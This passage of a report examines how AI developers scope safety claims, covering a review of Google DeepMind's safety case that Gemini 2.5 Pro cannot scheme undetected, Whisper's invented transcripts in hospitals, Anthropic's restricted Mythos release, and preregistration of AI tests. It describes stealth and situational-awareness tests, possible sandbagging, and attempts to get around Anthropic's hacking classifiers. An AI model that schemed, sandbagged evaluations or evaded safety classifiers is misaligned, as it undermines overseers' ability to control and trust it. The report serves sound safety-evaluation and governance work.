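Google DeepMind tested the two abilities separately. In five stealth tests, it gave the model a goal it could reach only by avoiding suspicion, and compared the model's score with those of people who did the same task. Eleven awareness tests checked whether the model could work out relevant facts about the environment it was running in and act on them. The model had 50 attempts at each test, and the safety case depended on it doing badly.

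Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests, according to the company's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It succeeded in about 44 and 35 percent of attempts at two of the stealth tests, similar to human performance. It never succeeded at eight of the awareness tests, and its highest success rate on the other three was 42 percent. The company concluded that the model was below its "critical capability level", the point at which the company could no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

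The near-human stealth results do not defeat the argument, because the second premise holds if the model lacks awareness. However, Phuong and colleagues called their pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and acknowledged that they had few human scores for comparison and that those scores varied a lot.

### Who reviewed it and what they could see

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. The project involved the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. The reviewers worked mainly from the published paper, the company's safety framework and Gemini's model card. Phuong clarified the intended main claim before they started, and Google DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers did not receive a list of hazards, a description of the system as deployed or details of its oversight,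 if the company had written such documents.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method of breaking a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence and then looking for anything that could defeat each part. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, drew its own model of the system, worked out routes to severe harm, and wrote three counter-arguments.

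Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, a technique safety engineers use to counter the natural optimism of people who write safety cases. They also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they did not know whether the company had used it for one. Their objections therefore identify points the safety case leaves unproven, and are not evidence that Gemini is dangerous. They praised the company for publishing the argument and its tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

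### What the case covered

The main claim, shown in a diagram, is that "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm", even if the model is misaligned. Read literally, this covers severe harm by any route. But the paper's text mostly discusses severe harm "via scheming", and its abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers concluded that the case was meant to cover only severe harm from misalignment. They could not tell whether it included harm from mistakes or from a person misusing a scheming model.

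The broad wording was apparently deliberate. The reviewers understood the company to be assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The claim's breadth depends on this assumption, which readers would not see from the claim alone.

A safety case can limit its operating domain in three places, and the reviewers found gaps in all of them.

| Part of the case | What it contained | What remained unclear |
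|---|---|---|
| Main claim | No severe harm, even from a misaligned model | How much harm is "severe", and whether misuse and mistakes count |
| Context | Internal deployment | Whether this means Google DeepMind or all of Google, and which tools and memory the model has |
| Assumptions | Oversight at least as strong as for human employees | Who reviews the model's work and how quickly they can intervene |

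These gaps matter because Google has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. A model confined to a small research team could do much less damage than one that helps maintain Android or Google Cloud.

The scope also determines which objections apply. The reviewers cite CrowdStrike's faulty software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a 2012 software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither required exceptional stealth. Both are good evidence that serious errors can pass ordinary oversight, and a scheming model might get a harmful change approved in the same way. But if the case covers only scheming, accidents are not direct counterexamples. Knight Capital's loss is also below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties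 from one incident.

### How far the tests support the claim

The eleven awareness tests provide less evidence than eleven independent tests would. Nine are variations on one task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it handles the tools badly, even if it understands its situation. The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the company's conclusion and two were weak evidence against it.

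Google DeepMind judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini lacks the abilities these tests measure, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks them in real use. In deployment, other software may give a model instructions, documents and a memory of earlier sessions, which could give it awareness that it did not show in a single test session. The company had also not ruled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

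### Whether it informed the release

Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether the safety case had helped Google decide to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only exploratory research. Google released the model in late March 2025, without a model card, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). The safety case paper came out in May, but an unpublished draft could still have informed the decision.

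The published test results are probably not the ones the company had at release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, records that the company had replaced its earlier stealth and awareness results with results from new versions of the tests. In September, the company's safety rules, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, described the capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. This suggests that the safety case was not a formal condition of release by then, but the rules came six months after the release.

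Google DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. It published a new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review. The new version therefore can't be a response to the published review, though the company may have seen the draft by then. Stealth and awareness now define a "tracked" level. A model that reaches this level must have periodic risk assessments, but the company requires a safety case only at the higher "critical" levels.

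### Changing the context and keeping the claim

A developer could use an unclear context to defend a claim that failed testing. For example, suppose a company builds an AI assistant for its engineers and claims that it "does not leak confidential data in internal use". The company will accept leaks in at most 1 percent of test tasks. The assistant leaks data in six of 300 tasks, all among the 100 in which it had web access.

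| Part of the case | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The assistant does not leak confidential data in internal use | Unchanged |
| Context | Engineers use it with or without web access | Engineers use it without web access |
| Result | 6 leaks in 300 tasks (2%): fail | No leaks in 200 tasks: pass |

A manager who reads only the main claim doesn't learn that "internal use" has changed its meaning, because the sentence is the same before and after. The company could get the same result by leaving the context alone and adding an assumption that a colleague checks every web request. If nobody makes those checks, the assistant will keep leaking data.

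The edit would be sound if the company switched off web access, recorded the change and tested again. The 200 clean tasks are also too few, since supporting a limit of 1 percent takes 299.

The review of Gemini's safety case found ambiguity, but no evidence that Google DeepMind had narrowed the case by removing a condition after seeing a bad result. The published main claim is wider than the evidence, whereas a developer trying to rescue a failed test would want a narrower one. The danger is that the company could reinterpret the case later. If an employee's mistake led Gemini to cause severe harm, the company could cite the paper's discussion of scheming to argue that the case had never covered mistakes, while a critic could quote the main claim to argue that it did.

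The reviewers recommend that the company either name scheming and the deployment setting in its main claim or add arguments about the other routes to harm. The first option would narrow the declared domain after the results were known, but for a good reason, since the claim would then match what the company had tested.

### The records that would settle it

The most useful record would be a dated copy of the main claim, context and assumptions from before the first test. An outsider could then check whether any condition is missing from the published case. The reviewers cite the paper's fourth public version, but comparing public versions can show only changes made after the paper first appeared.

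A dated record of the pass marks would show whether Google DeepMind chose them before it knew the scores. The papers sent to its Responsibility and Safety Council, which makes release decisions, would show whether the council received the safety case and in what form.

The company would also need a log of the tests and the model versions. It ran the stealth and awareness tests on the 25 March version and treated the results as good enough for the 6 May version. In its technical report, it applied its overall safety conclusion to versions up to 17 June. This may be reasonable if the versions are similar, but each step extends the claim to a model on which the company did not run these tests.

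The set of tests can change too. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind refers to five stealth tests in one passage and four in another, and gives the model's score as one out of four. To compare this with Gemini 2.5 Pro's two out of five, a reader needs to know which test the company left out and whether it did so before or after seeing the score.

### Proposals for more structured safety cases

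Several proposals from 2026 would make such changes easier to see. Barrett and colleagues want developers to state which decision a safety case supports, which version of the system it covers, and what changes to the model or its deployment would invalidate it. Phuong and colleagues had limited their safety case to Gemini's "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers considered this too informal and asked for measurable limits, such as a capability score at which the case expires.

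Lee, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, offer reusable safety case templates in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). They distinguish claims that assert a property, claims about a system's capabilities and "constraint-based" claims, which limit the operating boundary. In the invented example, "the assistant has no web access" would be a constraint-based claim. The company would then need evidence that it had blocked access, and it could not add or drop the limit without visibly changing a claim.

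They also propose software to manage safety cases. A "builder" would save a new version after each round of design or testing and link every risk to its safeguards and results. A "validator", run by a government body or an accredited third party, would check that the case is complete and its evidence authentic. A "registry" would keep the approved versions so that oversight bodies could trace changes.

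The registry might miss the most important change, because a developer whose model fails a test could edit the context and submit only the version that passes. To catch this, the registry would have to hold the versions from before testing as well as the approved ones. Lee and colleagues have good reason not to freeze the case before testing, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it. A developer who learns something new should be able to change the case, as long as the old version and the result that prompted the change stay on file.

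Under Google DeepMind's current framework, from April 2026, the company must submit any material update to a safety case for internal review. This resembles the recorded procedure of a locked domain, but the rule applies only to models at a critical level, and the company decides which updates are material.

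## Model cards, warnings and restricted release

People who use an AI model are more likely to see its model card than a safety case, which most of them never see. The card lists the developer's intended and excluded uses, but a list alone does not stop anyone from using the model in other ways. OpenAI warned against high-risk uses of its Whisper speech model, but hospitals still adopted tools built on it. Anthropic instead limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to users it chose.

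### Excluded uses written after the results

A model card reports test results, so the developer can't finish it until the tests are over. Yet the original proposal for model cards, presented at a conference in January 2019, defines the intended uses as those "envisioned during development". Developers therefore usually describe their earlier intentions after they have seen how the model performed.

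Choosing which uses to exclude after testing has clear benefits. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the section of the model card on excluded uses on the warning labels on food and toys. They wanted it to name settings in which people might wrongly try the model, and to recommend a more suitable model where one exists. A developer often learns only from testing that a program fails on short texts, and a warning added at that stage still helps readers.

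The intended use also affects which results the card contains, because Mitchell and colleagues tell developers to consider it when choosing which groups to compare. If the makers of the sample smile detector had decided that it was for younger audiences before choosing the groups, they might have left older men out of the analysis, and readers would not have seen the bad result.

### What published cards contain

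Most of the evidence on how people fill in model cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on the site, found that 67 percent had a card. The median card was about 238 words long, which leaves little room to describe tests and limits.

Estimates of how many cards list excluded uses are rough. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and puts the figure at roughly 60 percent, but also includes it among the categories that fell below 50 percent, so one of these must be wrong. *Learning From the Best* (2026) used a keyword search and found material on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards, but a card could count without excluding any use.

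Model cards often state the intended domain without the test results that would explain it. In a 2024 study of 32,111 model cards, Liang and colleagues found that only 17 percent had a section on limitations and only 15 percent had one on evaluation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites their work in arguing that the cards serve developers better than people who have to decide whether to rely on a model.

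All these figures describe cards at a single moment. Nobody seems to know how often developers add an excluded use after release, or how often a bad result prompts them to. Researchers could find out from the earlier versions of each card, which Hugging Face keeps, but they would miss any change a developer made before first publishing the card.

### Whisper in hospitals

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in September 2022. Anyone can download it, and its licence permits any use. In the model card, OpenAI named AI researchers as the main intended users but noted that other developers might also find the model useful. It recommended against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and warned that transcripts might include words nobody had spoken. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not hold people to the intended uses once the model was public.

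*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the speech-to-text model Whisper invents text. The researchers ran about 13,000 short clips through the model in 2023, some from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained an entire invented phrase or sentence. The researchers judged 38 percent of these inventions harmful, for instance because they added violence to an innocent remark.

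An error rate of 1 percent per clip can mean a much higher rate per conversation. If a medical consultation were as long as 90 such clips, and each clip had an independent 1 percent chance of containing invented content, the chance of at least one invention would be 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60 percent. Errors probably cluster around silences and poor sound, so the true figure could be quite different, but a hospital should not assume that only 1 in 100 consultations would be affected.

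In October 2024 Garance Burke and Hilke Schellmann of the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla. The tool had transcribed an estimated 7 million medical visits. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language and said it was working on the problem of invented text, so the tool's error rate may have been lower than the one Koenecke and colleagues measured. But Nabla deleted the recordings, citing data safety, so a doctor who doubted a note could not check it against the audio.

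Doctors make decisions based on the notes a program writes, but a hospital could argue that it was respecting the model card because the program itself does not decide anything. OpenAI could have removed this ambiguity by naming medical records as an excluded use.

OpenAI disclosed Whisper's known weakness but still can't make people follow its warning. It has sold newer transcription models since March 2025, but it can't recall copies of Whisper that others have downloaded. Nabla's business has grown to about 85,000 clinicians, by its own count in June 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have narrowed Whisper's domain after testing, since there is no public record of an earlier plan to offer it for high-risk work.

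### The tests of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, out of concern that it was too good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a test using known flaws in the Firefox browser. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete attack by morning.

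Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, a sample so small that the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The simulated network had no active defenders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

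Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI, a research group, reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic could have released its model freely, because OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5 too. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted access only to vetted researchers and partners.

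*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the test results were one of Anthropic's main reasons for the limited release. Anthropic therefore chose the domain after seeing the results. However, the restriction does not make the model look better, because the company published the alarming results and gave them as a reason for it.

### Who got access, and how it widened

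According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company first gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. They could use it only through Anthropic or one of three cloud services, so Anthropic could cut off a user, which OpenAI could not do with Whisper. Another document titled *Project Glasswing*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic monitored these partners for misuse but did not block their requests.

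| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organizations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries, subject to security requirements |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, with safeguards; existing partners get Mythos 5, with safeguards on hacking lifted |
| 12 June | Nobody, after a US government order |
| Late June | More than 100 US companies and agencies regain Mythos 5, then other users regain both models |
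| 21 August | Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product get Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |

The public version, Claude Fable 5, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check requests to Fable 5 and send those about hacking, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. With the classifiers in place, Fable 5 made no progress on the company's hacking tests, although nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. In a separate exercise, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the classifiers and found no general method, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

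A week before this release, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for general access. On 9 June it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The two statements may be consistent, because in the first Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and it admitted that those on Fable 5 also caught harmless requests. But the April announcement had set no pass mark for general release, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards met a fixed standard or Anthropic settled for a lower one.

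Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching both off for everyone. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards, but said the method had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. If that is right, the method showed that the safeguards were imperfect, as Anthropic had already said, but not that Fable 5 was more dangerous than competing models.

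Access to Anthropic's models returned at the end of June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company agreed to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. The government had already arranged to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but its standards were unclear. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said the testing centre should publish what it is testing for as well as who it is testing with.

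Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the October programme, in which the user's access level determines which safeguards the company relaxes. Independent researchers can apply for Defense Access, while organizations on business plans can apply for any level. Restricting access this way enforces the intended domain far better than a warning does, but it also gives a company considerable power over its customers' security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

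### Results with and without safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show that the same model can be safe or dangerous depending on its safeguards. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should test models with and without safeguards and report both results. The test without safeguards estimates how much harm someone could do after getting around them, and the test with safeguards measures how often the model refuses dangerous requests.

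| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses | Offer it online or for download |
| Not dangerous | Often complies | Perhaps release it, but improve the safeguards before the next model |
| Dangerous | Refuses | Offer it online only, and protect the model from theft |
| Dangerous | Often complies | Hold it back until the safeguards are stronger |

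A company that reports only results with safeguards could describe a dangerous model as one that refuses bad requests. Readers would not learn how much depends on the safeguards, just as buyers of the delivery robot would not learn how it behaves in rain. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice and found that OpenAI had published results both with and without safeguards for o1. Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic only results without them for Claude 3 and 3.5. Anthropic's choice was less flattering, but it left outsiders unable to judge the safeguards.

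In a demonstration, Bowen and colleagues asked four models 39 dangerous chemistry questions. GPT-4o complied with about half, and the other three with 10 to 15 percent. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from multiple-choice questions that models rarely refuse. GPT-4o and o1 scored 70 to 75 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45 percent.

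The conclusion depends heavily on what score counts as too dangerous. If the limit is 60 percent, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any release, but if it is 80 percent, all four models might be acceptable. A company that set the limit after seeing the scores could therefore reach whichever conclusion it wanted, even if it published both sets of results.

Critics could object that a safety case needs only one sound argument, so it may be enough to show either that a model lacks dangerous abilities or that it reliably refuses harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues reply that the second set of results helps a company prepare for stronger models and for failed safeguards. This reply is most convincing for models that people can download, because users can remove the safeguards. Publishing details could help attackers, so the proposal would let companies send sensitive results to government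 bodies and tell the public only whether a model had crossed a set threshold.

### Safety rules that changed just before a release

Large developers also publish rules on what they must do before releasing a powerful model. Changing those rules late can have the same effect as narrowing a domain, because the developer then has less to prove.

Anthropic's policy requires stronger protection against theft of a model once it might help people make biological weapons. On 14 May 2025 the company amended this standard, called ASL-3, so that it no longer required protection against certain insiders. The exemption covers employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put the ASL-3 protections in place.

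Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its standard at the last minute so it could meet its own requirements. He also pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees the exemption covered. Anthropic called the change minor and said that this level targets a limited set of attackers, while higher levels cover the most capable ones. It also announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights.

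Theft by employees with legitimate access is among the hardest to prevent, so the exemption may be reasonable. The timing supports Greenblatt's suspicion, but no public document shows that Anthropic had tested its security against the old standard and failed. Anthropic could have settled the question by publishing an assessment against that standard alongside the amendment.

OpenAI published a new version of its rules, the Preparedness Framework, on 15 April 2025, one day before it released its o3 and o4-mini models. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would deal with it through other policies. It also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and promised to announce any such change. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company had also dropped a requirement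 to test specially trained versions of its models, without listing this among the changes.

OpenAI probably could have released o3 without removing the persuasion test, because it had rated earlier models as medium risk on persuasion and its old rules allowed it to release them. Leaving the removal out of the list of changes is harder to defend, because a reader who relied on the list would not have known that a test had been dropped.

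In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense to be bound alone while competitors raced ahead. Six weeks later the company withheld Mythos Preview. Its safety policy did not require this, according to *Overview*, part of the same third-party summary of the system card. The most cautious release decision described here was therefore voluntary, and the company could reverse it.

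### Intended purpose in European law

European law gives developers less freedom to choose which statement of a system's intended domain counts. Under the AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" depends on its advertising as well as its instructions. If a company sold a transcription tool with "not for medical use" in the manual but a doctor in the advertisements, a regulator could treat medical use as part of the intended purpose. This resembles the American rule that a medical device's maker may not promote it for uses outside its indications.

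The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must assess the risks of both intended use and such misuse. If a provider of hiring software excluded use on small groups of applicants in its manual, but could foresee that employers would use it on them anyway, it would still have to assess the resulting risks and take suitable measures against them.

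An exclusion can still shift responsibility to someone else. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of another firm's system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help with information and technical access, unless it clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. This gives developers a legal reason to write broad exclusions, regardless of their test results.

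The Article 9 duty covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of regulated products. A program that only writes up medical notes may not count as high-risk, so the duty might not apply to a case like Whisper's.

The definitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 9 was due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have also had to document a model's intended tasks and their policy on acceptable use. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027.

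## Registering the domain before testing

A regulator may not know whether a developer declared its system's operating domain before or after seeing the test results. Preregistration can settle this, because a third party keeps a dated copy of the domain, tests and pass criteria. Medical researchers have registered trials this way for about 20 years, and several groups have proposed similar systems for AI.

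### Whether registration works in medicine

In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish new trials only if the researchers had registered them before enrolling the first patient. A registry entry describes the patients, the treatment and the outcomes the researchers will measure. The most important outcome, such as deaths within 28 days, is called the primary outcome. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries, according to Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026).

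Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 on 55 large trials funded by the US heart, lung and blood institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. All the later trials had registered their primary outcome in advance and none of the earlier ones had, so registration may have stopped researchers from promoting whichever outcome looked best. But other things also changed after 2000, such as improvements in ordinary care that made it harder for a new treatment to do better.

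Registration does not prevent researchers from reporting a different outcome from the one they registered. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues found in 2009 that the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 31 percent of properly registered trials. In 19 of the 23 cases where they could judge the effect, the change favoured a statistically significant result.

### The COMPare project

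In late 2015 Ben Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford began checking papers soon after publication. Their project, COMPare, covered every trial that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks. All five had endorsed guidelines that required authors to report each planned outcome and explain any change.

Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction. On average, the papers correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones, and each included about five undeclared new outcomes. COMPare did not test whether the changes made the treatments look better.

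The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published every letter, *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none of their 31. The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and the protocol. Few readers will do that, since a careful comparison can take hours.

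The editors of *Annals* objected, more reasonably, that COMPare treated the first registry entry as the standard, although such entries are often vague or out of date, and ignored later amendments. A researcher may change an outcome for good reason before seeing any data, but under the guidelines the paper should mention the change. Outsiders also often could not check the editors' account, because only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before they began.

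The same could happen with a registry of operating domains. If nobody compares the brochure with the registry entry, a developer could register a robot for all weather and then sell it for dry weather only, without disclosing the change.

Trials of medical AI are harder to check in one respect, because the researchers can change the software as well as the outcome measure. Under the 2020 CONSORT-AI guidelines, researchers should therefore report the algorithm's version and the rules on which inputs the trial accepted, such as scans above a certain quality. Those rules are part of the operating domain. Martindale and colleagues reviewed 65 such trials in 2024 and found that most followed most of the guidelines. But the trial reports often omitted the algorithm's version and a reference to the study protocol, both of which an outsider would need for a check like COMPare's.

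### Proposals for AI tests

The most detailed proposal for AI is *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a protocol that divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators file the goals, design and plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting the full data. They specify the evaluation's purpose, the setting in which people will use the system, the version and behaviour to be tested, the success criteria, the methods and the planned analysis. At the end, they file their report next to the plan and explain every deviation.

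One of their worked examples compares two facial recognition systems. Its plan lists the accuracy measures, the groups to compare by race, gender and age, and the conditions to vary, such as lighting and movement. A supplier that had filed this plan could not omit its results for poor lighting unnoticed.

The filing can be private, but Carro and colleagues see an advantage in making it public. Reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, which would be awkward for a developer that had secretly finished the tests.

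The protocol does not cover how to use the results to decide whether and where to deploy a system. A robot maker could therefore register heavy rain as a test condition, report the failures honestly and then declare a dry-weather domain, without departing from its plan. In a filing about the domain, the developer also needs to state what it will claim after each possible result.

Vaccaro's template for experiments on how AI agents behave provides a model for that entry. It allows staged designs in which researchers set decision rules beforehand, such as using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90 percent. A fallback domain is the same kind of rule. If the robot fails in heavy rain, its maker will claim only light rain and dry weather.

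The template also calls for exact model versions, the full wording of prompts and a history of pilot tests. To show why, Vaccaro tested whether language models exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. She varied the model, the prompt, the question and three other choices, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, the models showed a strong anchoring effect, none or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as proof of a general effect. To prevent this, the template requires researchers to list every model and condition in advance and report the results for all of them.

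Official guidance is less specific. On 30 January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on benchmark tests of language models. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices for setting objectives, running tests and reporting results. According to a funding application on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, the draft compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

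In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in *Best Practice*. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to acknowledge what they have excluded. If they adjust a test as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. But the guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it too leaves the choice of domain open.

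Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would give outside auditors more of the work in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They suggest that auditors register their questions, measures and success criteria before the results are known, and that a contract fix the scope of each audit. The audit report would list every excluded risk and the reason for excluding it. Their examples of reasons are limited resources, irrelevance and denial of access, but not a bad result.

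Few evaluators seem to do any of this yet. Carro and colleagues cite Britain's AI Security Institute as one that uses preregistration. The Manifund applicant read 29 case studies from a Singapore programme for testing AI products, but could work out the rule for passing in only three of them. The applicant is raising money to solve this problem and so has a reason to stress it, but the Manifund page also cites a separate project that looked for preregistrations of 635 benchmarks and found almost none.

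### What a published hash proves

A developer may not want to publish its plan before the test, because the plan could reveal a new product or the test questions. It can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan instead. The common hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file that produces the same string.

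The developer writes the plan, computes its hash and sends the hash to an independent time-stamping service, which signs it together with the date. After the test, the developer publishes the plan. Anyone can then compute the hash again, and if it matches, that exact plan existed by that date. If the plan is short and predictable, a rival could guess it by hashing every likely version, so the developer should add a long random string to the plan before hashing it and publish both together after the test.

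The Manifund project PRML offers free software for this. It puts nine facts about a test into a file, hashes the file and obtains a time stamp. This proves only that the pass mark existed by a certain date. The applicant says it proves that the pass mark "was locked first", but the developer might have run the test a week earlier. According to the project page, the software cannot yet tie a plan to evidence from the test run.

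Readers also can't tell from one hash whether the developer has published others. With ten conditions, there are 1,023 possible domains. A developer could write a plan for each, publish all the hashes under different names, and later reveal only the plan that fits the results.

A developer could also use one plan and secretly repeat the test. If a system fails in exactly 0.5 percent of runs and the plan requires 598 runs without a failure, the system has a 5 percent chance of passing. With up to ten attempts, the chance of passing at least once rises to 40 percent, and the developer can publish the passing attempt with a valid time stamp. Failed attempts take fewer runs, because the developer can stop each one at the first failure.

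A registry could solve this problem, which cryptography can't. The registry would have to identify each developer, list all its entries, and publish a result or a reason for withdrawal for each one. An outside laboratory could also choose the test cases after the registration date and run the test itself, so that the developer couldn't try the test beforehand.

### A sample entry

Suppose the maker of the delivery robot has fitted better wheels and a heated camera cover, and now wants to claim that fewer than 0.5 percent of runs fail. The maker hopes to sell the robot for use in all rain, but would accept a narrower domain.

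| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Delivery robot, version 2.0, with the hash of its software |
| Locked domain | City pavements, day and night, dry weather and all rain |
| Light-rain fallback | The same, if no rain above 4 mm an hour has fallen in the past hour |
| Dry fallback | The same, if no rain at all has fallen in the past hour |
| Failure | A collision, or a breakdown that blocks the pavement |
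| Test | 598 runs each in dry weather, light rain and heavy rain, on routes that an outside laboratory picks after registration |
| Pass mark | No failures in the 598 runs |
| Decision rule | Judge dry weather, then light rain, then heavy rain; stop at the first that fails and claim only those before it |
| Earlier tests | Version 1.0 failed 6 of 900 dry runs and 24 of 100 runs in heavy rain |
| Enforcement | A rain sensor sends the robot to shelter at the limit |
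| Changes | Dated, with reasons; a change made after any result needs a fresh test |
| Publication | All results within 30 days, including those for weather the maker does not claim |

The limits refer to the past hour because a pavement stays slippery after the rain stops. If the robot passes in dry weather but fails once in light rain, the maker can claim only the dry fallback, even if the robot has a perfect record in heavy rain. The maker must still publish the failure in light rain and the results from heavy rain.

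The maker can collect the runs in whatever order the weather comes, as long as it counts the first 598 runs in each kind of weather and judges the three groups in the registered order.

### How many runs each claim needs

As calculated earlier, 598 runs without a failure support one claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.5 percent. With three claims, the maker might expect to need a stricter test for each, since it has three chances to pass by luck.

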